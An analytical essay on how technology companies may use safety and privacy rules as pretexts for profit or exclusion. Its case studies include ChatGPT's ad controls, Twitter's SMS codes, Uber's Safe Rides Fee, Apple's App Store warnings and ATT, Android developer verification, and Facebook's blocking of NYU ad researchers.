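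Unlike advertising uses, protections should usually be on by default. Most people will never open the settings, so a company that wants to protect them should turn on scam warnings for everyone. An outsider can therefore compare the two defaults. If an app turns on advertising uses for everyone but leaves users to find the scam warnings themselves, the company has chosen the more profitable default both times.

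Germany's federation of consumer organisations sued Snap's subsidiary over defaults of this kind in My AI, Snapchat's chatbot. Föhlisch explains in *LG Köln* that the Cologne Regional Court ruled on 17 September 2026 that a pre-ticked box does not count as consent. The court also held that the company needs explicit consent to process sensitive data, even when users volunteer it to the chatbot.

Rijo (2026), in *Snap faces up to 250,000 euros per breach over My AI chats*, reports that the judges also barred Snap from making alcohol and gambling default ad topics for teenagers. Concern for teenagers can't explain those defaults, but carelessness might, if someone at Snap turned on one list of topics for every account and forgot to filter it by age.

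### ChatGPT's advertising controls

OpenAI presents ChatGPT's ad settings as advertising controls, not safety measures, so they are not evidence that any safety measure is a pretext. They are still a useful example because OpenAI describes them in enough detail to show how much can keep running after a partial opt-out. The table follows that description.

| What the user does | What stops | What continues |
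|---|---|---|
| Turns off ad personalization | The use of other chats, ad history and saved topics to choose ads | Ads chosen from the current chat, with general location and language |
| Turns off only past chats and memory | The use of past chats and memory to choose ads | Ads, which can still reflect how the user reacted to earlier ones |
| Deletes ads data | The use of that data to choose ads | Storage for up to 30 days |
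| Uses a Temporary Chat | Ads in that chat | Ads in other chats |
| Chooses the ad-free version of the Free plan | All ads in ChatGPT | ChatGPT, with fewer messages and tools |

With personalization turned off, someone who asks ChatGPT how to move out after a separation can still see an ad chosen from that conversation. OpenAI's description does not make clear whether this setting stops advertisers from reaching users through uploaded contact lists.

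Regulators in Germany noticed the gap before personalized ads reached the country. Meike Kamp, Berlin's data-protection commissioner, warned on 2 October that even the ads OpenAI calls "generic" use the contents of the current chat, according to Novaknown's *ChatGPT Ads Can Find You by Your Prompts and Your Phone Number* (2026). Her office advised people to use Temporary Chat, opt out and clear their history. The regulators in Hamburg and Lower Saxony published notices around the same time.

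Stiftung Datenschutz's *DatenschutzWoche vom 05. Oktober 2026* (2026), a German data-protection newsletter, reports OpenAI's statement that it neither creates nor uses profiles for generic ads. OpenAI and Kamp can both be right, because a program can choose an ad based on the current conversation without keeping a profile. But users who think "generic" means everyone sees the same ad are mistaken.

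OpenAI also promises not to show ads near sensitive topics such as health and politics. Senator Ed Markey pointed out in January that this left open whether a sensitive conversation could influence an ad shown later. Novaknown also distinguishes where an ad appears from what earlier chats have added to memory. A user with personalization turned on could discuss an illness on Monday without seeing ads and still not know whether that conversation affected an ad on Tuesday.

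The rules also differ by region. OpenAI's EU policy requires users to opt in to personalized ads, whereas the general help article describes personalization as something users can turn off. That difference probably comes from European law, so the EU default is weak evidence of what OpenAI would choose for itself.

OpenAI's EU ad policy seems to have loosened over the summer. Digiday's *ChatGPT ads land in U.K. as OpenAI outlines EU privacy rules* reported that under the version of 2 June, OpenAI would show ads only to people who had explicitly opted in. *ChatGPT-Werbung* (Cornelißen, 2026) found that by late August, OpenAI required consent only for personalized ads and relied on its legitimate interests to show generic ones. Digiday may have meant only personalized ads, but a user who remembered the June report would have expected to see no ads without opting in.

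People on ChatGPT's Free plan can avoid ads if they accept fewer messages and give up tools like image generation and deep research. Subscribers to Go, a paid plan that includes ads, would have to switch to Free first. When someone on the ad-free version reaches a limit, ChatGPT may show a button that turns ads back on.

OpenAI has a fair reason to set lower limits for free users who see no ads, since it has to pay for their computing and they bring in nothing. Limits that save as much as the ads would have earned replace the lost income. If ads would have earned $1 a month from a user and the limits save $4 of computing, they also push people towards the ads or a subscription. OpenAI doesn't publish how much ads earn per user or how much the limits save.

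A company could attach a similar penalty to opting out of secondary use of safety data. If the invented app took away group chats from anyone who refused to let advertisers match their security phone number, it would be hard to explain this as a safety decision, because group chats don't become more dangerous when the advertising team loses access to the number.

### Marketing cookies

A separate setting controls how OpenAI advertises its own products elsewhere. The company told users in an email dated 30 April 2026 that it now shared limited data with advertising partners to promote its products on services such as Instagram. The Decoder's *ChatGPT now tracks users for ads by default* reports that the magazine WIRED found the setting switched on automatically for two free accounts, but not for paying users.

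OpenAI says the data can include a cookie ID, an IP address, and a hashed email address or phone number. Its partners use these identifiers to find the same person on their own services. They may also learn whether the person signed up for the free version or visited a page about a particular OpenAI product. OpenAI says it does not share conversations or uploaded files for this purpose.

Users can turn off the sharing under "Marketing Privacy" in their account settings. People who aren't logged in have to repeat the choice in every browser they use. This opt-out is separate from the one for personalized ads inside ChatGPT, so a user who chooses only one may wrongly think they have opted out of both.

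WIRED's test was far too small to establish how many accounts had the setting on, but the difference between free and paying users fits the purpose OpenAI gives. The company wants to sell subscriptions, and its example is an ad for the Pro plan aimed at a free user. More than 90% of ChatGPT users don't pay, so the default applied to the group with the most potential customers, who had to opt out to avoid it.

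### Twitter's charge for text-message codes

A company can also let paying customers avoid a restriction. For example, businesses that buy access to AI models can sometimes get zero data retention, which isn't available to consumers. Such an exemption makes sense as a safety decision if paying customers pose less risk or if payment deters abuse. Otherwise, it suggests the company cares less about the restriction than it claims.

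In February 2023, Twitter announced that only subscribers to its paid service, Twitter Blue, could keep using text messages for two-factor authentication. Everyone else had until 20 March to switch to an authentication app or a physical security key, which remained free. Twitter said it made the change because "bad actors" had abused authentication by phone number.

Many readers took this to mean that text messages were insecure, with good reason, because criminals can trick or bribe phone company employees into handing over someone's number. Techdirt reports that Microsoft had told people to stop using text codes and that Google began moving its users to other methods in 2017.

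But security doesn't explain why subscribers could keep text authentication. The headline of Sophos' *Twitter tells users pay up* highlights the oddity that customers had to pay to keep using the less secure method. Twitter also said it would switch off text authentication for anyone who missed the deadline, leaving people who did nothing with only a password. A company worried about stolen accounts would have tried harder to avoid that.

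Fraud against Twitter itself explains the exemption better. Some phone companies earn money for each text they deliver. Elon Musk, who owned Twitter, said dishonest ones created huge numbers of bot accounts that kept requesting codes, which Twitter paid to send. Inquirer Technology's *Twitter to charge users to secure accounts via text message* reports that Musk replied "Yup" when a user wrote that this fraud cost the company $60 million a year and was behind the new rule.

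A subscription makes that kind of fraud unprofitable. Twitter Blue cost $8 a month on the web. If a dishonest phone company earned 10 cents from each text, every bot would have to request 80 codes a month to cover its subscription, and an account that did so would be easy to spot. So "bad actors" may have been an accurate description, even though many people took it to mean different criminals.

The dates support this explanation. Musk described the fraud in a recorded discussion on 20 December 2022, quoted by Commsrisk, a site about telecommunications fraud, so he can't have invented that account in response to criticism in February. This holds even though the sources disagree about when Twitter published its reasons. Techdirt says that Twitter did so on a Friday, after a journalist had written about the change, and backdated the post to the previous Wednesday. Commsrisk maintains that Twitter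 broke the news itself on the Wednesday.

Commsrisk also argues that cutting losses on text messages is very different from charging for security to raise revenue. Twitter's rule looks more like cutting losses, since it probably saved far more than it earned. To bring in $60 million a year at $8 a month, Twitter would have needed 625,000 new subscribers, and few people would pay $96 a year for text codes when an authentication app is free.

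But the cost explanation doesn't cover every feature of the rule. Musk said in December that the $60 million did not include North America, yet the rule applied there too. He had also tried a narrower remedy, cutting off any phone company with a fraud rate above 10%, which he said "caused some havoc in many parts of the world". After that, Twitter may have wanted one simple rule for every country, and it may also have welcomed another reason for people to subscribe.

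### X's blue check

In November 2022, Musk began selling Twitter's blue check to anyone who bought a subscription. Until then, Twitter had given it free to prominent people and organisations after confirming who they were. Within days of the change, someone bought a check for a fake account of the drug company Eli Lilly and announced that insulin was free.

Musk argued that charging would help against bots, and he had a point about large networks. Someone running 10,000 accounts with checkmarks would have to pay $80,000 a month. But an impersonator needs only one account, and if a fake bank representative can take $500 from a single victim, an $8 monthly subscription barely reduces the profit. A fee deters abusers only when it exceeds what they expect to earn from the account, so it works much better against bulk spam than against a convincing impersonation.

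On 5 December 2025, the European Commission fined the company, by then called X, €120 million in the first fine under the Digital Services Act. The Commission found that the blue check misled users because buying one did not confirm the account holder's identity. In the Commission's view, the check exposed people to scams, including impersonation fraud (Pingen, 2026, *EU Fines X €120 Million in First DSA Non-Compliance Decision*).

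X broke the DSA by suggesting that it had verified people when it hadn't, according to UKE's *European Commission imposes first fine under the DSA* (2025), a notice from Poland's communications regulator. The law didn't require X to verify anyone, and X could have sold the same subscription with a badge that said "subscriber". By keeping the old symbol, X sold buyers some of the trust it had gained from Twitter's identity checks.

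The decision makes no finding on why X made the change. The fine also covered two other breaches, so it doesn't show how much X was penalized for the blue check alone. Bellissens (2026), in *European Commission fines X €120 million under the Digital Services Act*, notes that the Commission issued the fine two years after opening its proceedings and took the breaches' gravity, duration and impact into account. X appealed to the EU's General Court in February 2026.

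Still, the design of the paid check mark favours a commercial explanation. Subscribers could buy the symbol without the identity check that had made it useful to everyone else. If X had mainly wanted to protect people from impersonators, it could have charged for the symbol and used some of the money to confirm buyers' identities.

### Uber's Safe Rides Fee

A company may also name a charge after safety. In 2014, Uber added a mandatory $1 Safe Rides Fee to U.S. trips on UberX, its cheaper service in which drivers used their own cars. It told riders the fee supported its "continued efforts" on safety, including background checks, vehicle checks, driver safety education, in-app safety features and insurance.

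*Super Pumped* (2019), a history of Uber by the New York Times reporter Mike Isaac, gives a different account of the fee's origin. Employees who had worked on the fee told Isaac that Uber had devised it mainly to add a dollar of profit to every trip. It brought in nearly half a billion dollars, which Uber never set aside for safety. According to Isaac, the safety education for drivers was little more than a short online video course.

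This testimony is much stronger evidence of motive than anything a rider could have seen on a receipt, because it comes from people who knew how Uber made the decision. Former employees can have grudges or faulty memories, but several people who worked on a safety project would be unlikely to remember it as a way to raise profits.

Riders had sued Uber over its safety claims long before the book came out. In February 2016, the company agreed to pay $28.5 million to settle two class actions, and the parties later raised the sum to $32.5 million, about 6.5% of the fee's revenue. Uber admitted no wrongdoing. The riders' complaint was largely that Uber had advertised "industry-leading" background checks even though it did not fingerprint drivers, as some taxi regulators did. The settlement therefore did not establish how Uber had spent the fee revenue.

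As part of the settlement, Uber stopped using the name Safe Rides Fee, but it kept charging riders under the name Booking Fee. This is a rough version of the but-for test, and it shows that Uber didn't need the safety label to justify the fee in 2016, though the label may have made the fee easier to introduce in 2014.

### Comparing the charge with the spending

Uber paid for insurance and background checks throughout, and a company can pay such bills from its general account, so Isaac's finding that Uber never set the money aside does not mean that it spent nothing on safety. Setting the money aside would also be weak evidence that the fee improved safety. A company with a $12 million safety budget could put $10 million of fees into a special safety account, withdraw $10 million of its own money from the budget, and be no safer than before.

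A better test is to compare the charge with the spending it adds:

share that reaches safety = (spending with the fee − spending without it) ÷ fee

All three amounts are per trip, because total spending rises as a company grows, whatever it does with the fee. The figures in the next table are invented and assume a $1 fee.

| Safety spending per trip before the fee | After the fee | What it would have been without the fee | Share of the fee that reaches safety |
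|---|---|---|---|
| $0.80 | $0.80 | $0.80 | 0% |
| $0.80 | $1.70 | $0.80 | 90% |
| $0.80 | $1.70 | $1.60 | 10% |

The cases in the last two rows look the same in the company's accounts. They differ only in what would have happened without the fee. For example, insurers might have raised their prices anyway. An outsider can estimate this from the costs of similar companies that charge no fee, but will rarely know it exactly.

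The comparison also depends on what the company has told its customers. If it says that a new fee will make rides safer, the fee should lead to extra spending on safety. If it says only that the fee helps to cover the cost of safety, total safety spending only has to equal or exceed the money collected. Uber's phrase about "continued efforts" fits the weaker claim, and since its list included insurance, the company might have been able to meet that standard. The fee could then have been defensible as accounting even if its designers were thinking about profit.

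In Uber's defense, safety costs money, and charging for it is not in itself deceptive. A rider who pays $11 is no worse off if the receipt lists a $10 fare and a $1 fee, and an honest separate charge can help people see what protection costs. A company can also be sincere about safety without losing money on it.

The reply is right about charging, but it doesn't address the fee's name. A rider who believes a dollar buys better background checks may accept a price increase they would have resented as a higher fare. The name also makes the fee awkward to criticise, since few people want to argue against safe rides. If Uber meant the dollar as profit, riders accepted it for a reason Uber knew to be false.

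A company that wants to charge honestly can publish what it collects and what it spends. American air passengers pay a security fee set by law. In 2013, Congress raised it to $5.60 for a one-way trip and ordered that part of the money go towards reducing the federal deficit. Like Uber's fee, it has a misleading name, but anyone can look up the law and find out how much of the money goes elsewhere. Uber's riders had to wait five years to learn about their fee, until a reporter interviewed the people who had designed it.

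## Safety rules that shut out competitors and researchers

A company can profit from a safety rule without charging a fee or collecting data, by using the rule to control who may connect to its service, sell through it or study it.

Suppose sellers on the invented video and messaging app make $10 million a year in sales through its built-in shop, and the app keeps 30%, or $3 million. Some sellers want to link to their own websites, where they could charge less. The app bans outside links because some lead to phishing pages, which imitate real sites to steal passwords. If half the sales would otherwise move to the sellers' websites, the ban is worth $1.5 million a year to the app. An outsider who looked for secondary use, long retention or surplus data would find none of these, because the app makes the money by keeping sales in its own shop.

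The financial benefit of other kinds of exclusion is harder to estimate. For example, a ban on automated access keeps out bots and rivals' tools, but also researchers whose findings might worry advertisers.

### Van Loo's privacy pretexts

In *Privacy Pretexts* (2022), the law professor Rory Van Loo argues that companies like Amazon, Meta and Google's parent, Alphabet, keep information from competitors in the name of privacy. Financial institutions under investigation have also cited their customers' privacy as a reason to withhold files from the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, an American regulator. Van Loo uses the term "data allies" for those shut out, meaning the digital helpers, competitors and regulators who need personal data to act in the interests of the people it describes. For example, an app that finds someone a cheaper bank account may need to read their transactions, which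 the bank could refuse to share.

Van Loo accepts that most pretexts contain "an element of truth". Proving that a danger exists therefore does little to establish a company's motive, because sincere and insincere companies could both point to the same phishing links.

The element of truth in a pretext also makes it harder to decide how to respond. Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, obtained data on up to 87 million Facebook users through a personality quiz run by an academic. A rule that gave every researcher access would have included him. Van Loo wants the law to promote access for allies, which requires a way to tell them from people who only claim to be allies.

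### Four questions from competition law

Courts and competition authorities have long experience of dominant companies that defend a restriction as a safety rule. Their methods vary, but most of the reasoning comes down to four questions, asked here about the app's ban on links:

1. **Is the risk real?** The app should be able to show that outside links have led its users to phishing pages.
2. **Does the rule reduce it?** If most phishing arrives in private messages, a ban on links in shop listings will not help much.
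3. **Does the company follow the rule itself?** The app's own promotions might still link to its partners' websites.
4. **Would a less restrictive rule do?** The app could scan links, or allow them only from sellers it has checked.

The third question is whether the company applies the rule to itself. A company that believes a danger is serious should accept the same burden on its own products. An exemption can be innocent, since the company may have tested its own product more thoroughly than it can test another company's. A rule can also apply to everyone and still place no burden on the company. For example, a ban on outside shops doesn't burden the owner of the inside shop. An outsider should therefore compare the rule's burden on the company with its burden on others, as well as checking the wording.

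The outcome often depends on who has the burden of proof. In American antitrust cases, the challenger usually has to show that a less restrictive rule would work. The EU's Digital Markets Act (DMA) puts the burden on the largest platforms, which it calls gatekeepers. Article 6(4) requires them to allow apps and app stores from other companies. They may take measures to stop this software from endangering the integrity of the device or operating system, but only if those measures are "strictly necessary and proportionate" and the gatekeeper can justify them.

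Sometimes a rule passes all four tests and still harms competition. Douglas (2024), a law review article, compares privacy with patent rights and free speech, which can't be measured on the same scale as the interests that antitrust law protects. A court can't calculate what discount on a subscription would make up for a loss of privacy. The four tests, like the WTO's approach to Japan's spirits taxes, also reveal more about what a rule does than about why a company wanted it.

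### The Carterfone

An American regulator dealt with most of these questions in 1968. AT&T, which ran most of the country's telephone network, banned customers from attaching any equipment it had not supplied. Thomas Carter sold a device called the Carterfone, which let someone on a two-way radio talk to someone on the telephone. The user put an ordinary telephone handset into a cradle, and sound passed between the two systems without an electrical connection. AT&T argued that it had to control what people attached to the network to keep the network working.

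The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) found that the Carterfone did not harm the network. The FCC struck down the ban because the ban covered harmless devices as well as harmful ones, but it left AT&T free to propose a narrower rule. The FCC also called the ban discriminatory, since the telephone company allowed its own equipment for connecting radios to the network.

AT&T then let customers attach other companies' equipment, but only through a protective device that they had to rent from the telephone company. Customers who used the telephone company's own equipment didn't need one. In 1970, a National Academy of Sciences panel warned that uncontrolled connections could damage the network and injure workers, but it also concluded that technical standards with enforced certification could prevent this just as effectively as the protective devices. The FCC adopted such a system in 1975,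 which let manufacturers register equipment that met the standards and sell it for direct connection.

After AT&T lost the right to exclude competitors, it instead required their customers to rent the device. This is evidence about its motive, although the FCC did not have to decide what AT&T's managers believed.

### Apple's warning about outside purchases

Epic Games, the maker of Fortnite, sued Apple in 2020 over Apple's control of iPhone apps. Apple let people install apps only from its App Store and took up to 30% of digital purchases made in those apps. It defended this control partly on security grounds, because its staff review apps before users can install them.

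Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted security as a legitimate aim in 2021, and an appeals court agreed in 2023. Epic had used a version of the self-application test, pointing out that Mac owners can install software from outside Apple's store. Craig Federighi, Apple's head of software, testified that the Mac had an unacceptable amount of malware. The judge gave this little weight because Apple had always promoted the Mac as safe and Federighi had no comparable data for the iPhone. Epic still lost on this issue because it had to prove that a less restrictive system would protect iPhone users about as well, and it did not.

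Epic did win against a narrower rule that stopped developers from directing users to other ways to pay. IPWatchdog's *High Court Grants Cert in Apple’s Challenge to Ninth Circuit Contempt Ruling* (2026) recounts that the judge ordered Apple to allow buttons and links to outside payment pages. After the Supreme Court declined to hear Apple's first appeal in January 2024, Apple restricted the links' placement, design and wording, and charged a commission of 12% to 27% on purchases made through them. A developer who paid Apple 27% and a card processor 3% saved nothing over the usual 30%. By May 2024, only 34 of about 136,000 developers had applied to use the links.

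Apple made its safety claim in a full-screen warning and did not present the commission as a safety measure. When users tapped a link, Apple warned them that they were going to an external website and that Apple was not responsible for the privacy or security of purchases there. This was true, and some payment pages are fraudulent.

The judge made Apple hand over internal messages about the warning. In one, an employee wrote that the phrase "external website" "sounds scary, so execs will love it". Tim Cook, then Apple's chief executive, had asked for the warning to mention that Apple's privacy and security standards did not cover purchases on the web. On 30 April 2025, the judge held Apple in contempt of court, finding that it had designed the warning to put people off buying elsewhere.

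Outsiders had some reason to be suspicious before they saw the messages. A passenger paying for a ride in the Uber app gave card details to Uber, not Apple, and saw no such warning. Apple takes no commission on physical goods and services, so the warning appeared only where Apple stood to lose money. The messages are much stronger evidence because they record what the screen's designers wanted it to do. One employee's joke would prove little by itself, but it matched the screen that Apple's executives approved.

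Bloomberg Government's *Apple Loses Appeals Court Ruling in App Store Fight With Epic* (2025) reports that the appeals court upheld the contempt ruling on 11 December 2025. But the judge had banned all commissions on linked purchases, and the appeals court told her to reconsider what Apple could charge. The Next Web (2026) adds that the appeals court would not pause the contempt order while Apple went to the Supreme Court.

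In its Supreme Court filing, Apple (2026) argued that the original order did not mention commissions, so the lower courts had punished Apple for violating the order's "spirit". Crowell & Moring's *U.S. Supreme Court Will Consider Challenge to Contempt Order* (2026) reports that the Supreme Court took the case on 30 June 2026 and will decide when a company can be in contempt for violating an order's spirit. Law360's *'No Fair Ground Of Doubt'* reports that Epic replied that Apple had deliberately tried to get around the order. *32 States and D.C. Back Epic in Apple's Supreme Court Appeal* (Levytam, 2026) lists Spotify and Microsoft among the companies supporting Epic, and both have a commercial interest in lower App Store fees.

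The Supreme Court had not ruled by early December. If Apple wins, courts will have less power to punish companies for conduct that an order does not expressly forbid. The messages about the warning would still be good evidence of why Apple worded it as it did.

### App Tracking Transparency

In April 2021, Apple began requiring iPhone apps to ask permission before tracking people across other companies' apps and websites. The feature, App Tracking Transparency (ATT), shows a prompt where the user can allow the tracking or ask the app not to track. If the user refuses, the app cannot read the phone's advertising identifier, a code that lets companies recognise the same phone in different apps.

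ATT gave people a simple way to refuse tracking that many had never knowingly accepted. It also hurt companies that competed with Apple for advertising. Meta estimated that the change would cost it about $10 billion in revenue in 2022. Apple sells ads in the App Store, so it could gain some of the money advertisers stopped spending elsewhere. Developers who lost advertising income also had more reason to charge their users, and Apple would take a commission on those payments.

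Apple's own advertising did not trigger the prompt, because Apple defined tracking as combining data from different companies. There is a reasonable privacy argument for this definition. People expect Apple to know which apps they download from it, but they don't expect a torch app to send their location to a data broker. The definition also suited Apple's business, because Apple can learn a lot from its own store and services, while the developer of one small game knows only what people do in that game.

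France's competition authority declined to suspend ATT before its launch, but in March 2025 it fined Apple €150 million for the way it had operated ATT until July 2023. The authority accepted the aim of protecting privacy but objected to the method. Apple's prompt did not meet European consent law, so app publishers had to show a second request of their own. Users therefore had to agree twice to allow tracking, while one refusal was enough to block it.

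Apple at first did not ask users for consent to its own personalised ads, and later asked once. France's privacy regulator had advised that small changes to the ATT prompt would let publishers use it to obtain valid consent. Based on the French findings, ATT addressed a real risk but failed the last two of the four questions.

Italy's competition authority fined Apple about €98.6 million in December 2025. It objected mainly to Apple's making developers ask users for consent twice, which it considered out of proportion to the privacy gain, and found that Apple could have given users the same protection in a single step.

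In response to the French decision, Apple said that the prompt was the same for all developers, including Apple, and that the authority had not demanded any specific changes. The first claim is correct under Apple's definition of tracking. But identical wording is weak evidence that a rule treats everyone equally when the company that wrote the rule also defines what it covers.

German officials raised similar concerns in February 2025. In their preliminary view, users of other companies' apps could face up to four consent screens, compared with at most two for Apple's apps, and the wording encouraged people to accept Apple's requests and refuse the others. In October, Apple warned that it might have to withdraw ATT in Europe, and blamed intense lobbying. In December, the German authority began consulting publishers on Apple's offer to use neutral prompts, with similar wording and design,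 for its own apps and those of other companies.

The warning is hard to interpret, since a company might withdraw a privacy feature either because it thought regulators would make it useless or because the feature no longer gave it an advantage over its rivals. The German offer is clearer evidence about the design. It suggests that Apple could have treated itself and other developers more equally without giving up the protection, but it doesn't suggest that Apple failed to do so for commercial gain.

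### Identity checks for Android developers

Google announced in August 2025 that it would check the identity of everyone who makes apps for Android phones, including developers who never use its store, Google Play. Developers have to pay a fee, show government identification, and register each app's name and signing key, a secret code that proves an update comes from the same developer as the original app. Google-certified phones will no longer install unregistered apps in the normal way.

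#### The malware evidence

The main evidence in Google's *Android developer verification* (2026) is an analysis that found over 90 times more malware from "sideloaded" sources, meaning those outside an official store, than on Google Play. Malwarebytes' *Developer verification* reports that Google put the figure at 50 times when it first announced the plan. In a 2017 security report, Google wrote that phones using only Google Play were nine times less likely to get a harmful app than phones that also used other sources.

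*How Did That Get In My Phone?* (Kotzias, Caballero and Bilge, 2020) provides figures from outside Google. The researchers studied records from 12 million Android devices running a security company's software between June and September 2019. They counted an app as unwanted if enough antivirus programs flagged it, so the category included aggressive adware as well as malware. Of the apps people installed through Google Play, 0.6% were unwanted, compared with 3.2% for alternative app stores and 3.8% for downloads from the web.

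| Source | Comparison with Google Play | Times higher |
|---|---|---|
| Google, 2017 report | Phones that get harmful apps, if they also use other sources | 9 |
| Kotzias and colleagues, 2019 data | Share of apps that are unwanted, alternative stores | About 5 |
| Kotzias and colleagues, 2019 data | Share of installs that are unwanted, alternative stores | About 2.4 |
| Malwarebytes, relaying Google in 2025 | Malware from sideloaded sources | 50 |
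| Google, 2026 | Malware from sideloaded sources | Over 90 |

The 2.4 comes from the same study as the 5. Alternative stores accounted for 5.7% of all installs and 10.4% of unwanted ones, while Google Play accounted for 87% and 67%. Dividing the two ratios gives (10.4 ÷ 5.7) ÷ (67 ÷ 87), or about 2.4. The gap depends on what people count, and Google didn't specify in its announcement whether its 90 refers to apps, installs or infected phones.

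All these figures support Google's claim that the risk is real, but they are averages, and alternative stores differ widely. Kotzias and colleagues found that the stores run by Amazon and the phone maker Vivo were almost as safe as Google Play, while users of some other large stores were up to 19 times more likely to encounter an unwanted app. Two thirds of the unwanted installs came through Google Play, because most people use it.

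Malware figures don't show how much an identity check would help. Google argues that anonymous criminals can immediately replace a blocked app with a new one, whereas registered developers would put their own name at risk. Google also describes how scammers pressure people into ignoring security warnings. In a scam common in Southeast Asia, a caller claims that the victim's bank account is in danger and talks them into installing a "verification app", which then steals their login codes.

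Registration should make such attacks more expensive. It also helps against apps that copy a bank's name but carry a different signing key. Criminals could still pay someone else to register for them, and knowing who wrote an app does not make its code safe. Google has a good case that the check would reduce the risk, but the multiples it cites do not show by how much.

#### Objections from independent stores

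F-Droid, a volunteer-run store for open-source apps, had the most to lose from Google's registration rule because it often builds and signs apps itself, and their developers may not want to register. According to Android Authority, F-Droid said that it could not take over the developers' app identities or force them to register, and that the rule would end the project as people knew it. But Accrescent, a small store whose developers sign their own apps, saw no conflict between the rule and its way of distributing them, although it had to change its submission policy.

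Fifty-four organisations signed an open letter to Google, Keep Android Open's *Mandatory Developer Registration for Android App Distribution* (2026). They argued that Android already had less restrictive protections, such as malware scanning and warnings. They also objected that Google would learn through registration which apps its competitors were developing, and would gain the power to disable any app on Android. Some signatories, including the browser maker Brave and the email provider Proton, compete with Google, so they have commercial interests too.

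The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American digital rights group that signed the letter, argues that registration could give Google a new way to protect its app store monopoly. EFF points out that Google announced the checks while it was fighting a court order, from a separate case brought by Epic, that would stop it from punishing developers for using rival app stores. The timing supports EFF's suspicion somewhat, but Google had legal disputes over its store for years, so almost any announcement date would have fallen during one.

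#### Changes and the position in late 2026

Google has since made several concessions. Students and hobbyists can share apps with up to 50 devices, raised from 20, without paying a fee or providing government identification. Experienced users can install unregistered apps through what Google calls the advanced flow, or by using a developer tool on a computer. Google has also published a guide to registering apps on open-source stores.

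On their website, Keep Android Open, the campaigners count nine steps in the advanced flow, including a restart and a 24-hour wait, and call the flow a deterrent. It is a deterrent, but the wait has an obvious safety purpose, because a scammer who relies on panic will find it hard to keep a victim frightened for a whole day. The campaigners' stronger objection is that the flow runs through Google's own software service, which Google can change without updating Android.

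The rules took effect on 30 September 2026 in Brazil, Indonesia, Singapore and Thailand. Google had planned to cover every app there, but *Android's controversial new sideloading rules are officially here* (Keverenge, 2026) reports that they applied only to apps from participating stores. According to *Android developer verification will reach every install source* (Pogorelec, 2026), the checks will apply worldwide from January 2027, starting with Google Play and the stores of six phone makers, including Samsung and Vivo. They will reach all other sources over the following months.

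Google is beginning with large stores, at least some of which were already fairly safe. This order doesn't match the evidence well, because Google's malware figures concern sideloaded apps. But a cautious engineer might choose the same order, since large stores can prepare their catalogues and fewer apps will stop working. The order also leaves F-Droid until later, which Google would have little reason to do if it mainly wanted to get rid of F-Droid quickly.

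According to Pogorelec, registered apps now account for over 99% of Android installs. The rest could include both malware and volunteers' privacy tools, so the figure doesn't show how many of the excluded apps are harmful.

Google passes the simplest version of the self-application test, since developers on Google Play also have to verify their identity. But the requirement is a greater burden for developers outside Google Play. Google automatically registers 99% of the apps on Google Play, while developers who chose to avoid Google have to deal with it anyway. Google also learns about apps in rival stores without giving those stores similar information.

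A less restrictive rule could keep the identity check but let an independent body hold the register, or let stores with a good safety record vouch for their developers. Either change would take longer to set up, and a careless store could vouch for criminals. Alternatively, making everyone wait 24 hours before installing any outside app would require no identity documents, but it would inconvenience people who install safe ones.

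The European Pirate Party (2026) has asked the European Commission to investigate the programme under Article 6(4) of the DMA. Google would then have to show that the checks are strictly necessary. It might also have to show that unregistered apps endanger the phone or operating system. That is harder to argue about an app that tricks its user into handing over bank codes. The article allows other security measures for users, but not as default settings.

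Safety is a good reason for the identity check and the 24-hour wait, but a much weaker reason for requiring that only Google hold the register. Outsiders don't know whether Google considered an independent register, or why it might have rejected one.

### Facebook and the New York University researchers

A company can also use a safety rule to exclude researchers who don't compete with it. Researchers at New York University (NYU), led by Laura Edelson and Damon McCoy, ran a browser extension called Ad Observer. Volunteers installed it to copy the political ads Facebook showed them, along with Facebook's explanation of why they saw each one. The researchers used the copies to study how advertisers targeted voters and to find political ads that Facebook had failed to label.

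Facebook, now Meta, told them to stop in October 2020 and disabled their accounts on 3 August 2021. It said this protected people's privacy from unauthorised data collection, "in line with our privacy program under the FTC Order", which came from its $5 billion settlement in 2019.

The privacy concern had some basis, particularly after Cambridge Analytica. Facebook said the extension collected data about people who had never installed it. The researchers replied that these were advertisers, whose names were already public. Mozilla, the maker of Firefox, had reviewed the extension's code and found it did not collect personal posts or information about users' friends.

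The FTC rejected the legal argument two days later. Samuel Levine, the acting head of its consumer protection bureau, wrote to Mark Zuckerberg that the order did not stop Facebook from making exceptions for good-faith research in the public interest. He hoped the company was not using privacy "as a pretext to advance other aims". Levine also complained that Facebook had broken a promise to contact the FTC in advance. By then, Facebook had acknowledged that the order did not require it to disable the accounts.

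Facebook did not ask the regulator before blocking the accounts, and it did not restore them after the regulator replied. A company that had just paid $5 billion might well be overcautious about outside data collection, but that worry would also have been a strong reason to ask first, and the regulator's reply left Facebook free to restore the accounts. Since the block continued without the supposed legal duty, that duty cannot explain it.

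The remaining explanations are concern for privacy and a wish to avoid scrutiny. IFEX, a network of free-expression groups, takes the second view and argues that Facebook was protecting its advertisers' secrecy. It notes that Facebook had changed its website in January 2019, which temporarily stopped outside tools from collecting ad-targeting data. Facebook offered researchers its own Ad Library and a research portal, but IFEX calls the library unreliable and says researchers who used the portal had to let Facebook suppress their findings.

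The scope of the block also fits poorly with a privacy motive. When Facebook disabled the accounts, the NYU team lost access to the Ad Library's research tools and to CrowdTangle, a Facebook service for studying public posts. Neither was the source of the data Facebook said it was worried about. Companies sometimes suspend rule-breakers from all their services, so this doesn't prove that privacy was a pretext. But Facebook could have dealt with its stated concern by having an independent expert inspect the extension and asking the researchers to remove any field that identified a private person.

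## What outsiders can inspect

When Facebook disabled the New York University team's accounts, the researchers lost one way of studying its ads. Outsiders have other ways to learn what a company does with safety data, but few of them reveal why. The table ranks eight kinds of evidence, strongest first, by how much each can show about what a check does and the company's motive for using it.

| Evidence | Something it can show | Something it cannot show |
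|---|---|---|
| Court disclosure | Why managers approved a feature | Anything the lawsuit did not ask about |
| Inspection inside the company | Where data goes now | Why managers sent it there, unless inspectors can also read decision records |
| Regulators' orders | What a regulator found or alleged, and what the company must change | Whether the company has changed it |
| App code | What the app is able to send | Whether the company has switched the function on |
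| Network traffic | What leaves a device, and where it goes first | What the receiving server does with it |
| Controlled test accounts | How a service treats one kind of user | How often it treats real users that way |
| Policy text and its past versions | What the company promised, and when | Whether it keeps the promise |
| Job adverts and investor statements | What the company plans to build or sell | Whether the plan involves safety data |

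Which evidence is best depends on the question. Emails from a lawsuit may be the best evidence of why the invented video and messaging app started matching phone numbers with advertisers' lists. But the emails could be five years old, so an inspector with access to the app's databases could better tell whether the matching continues.

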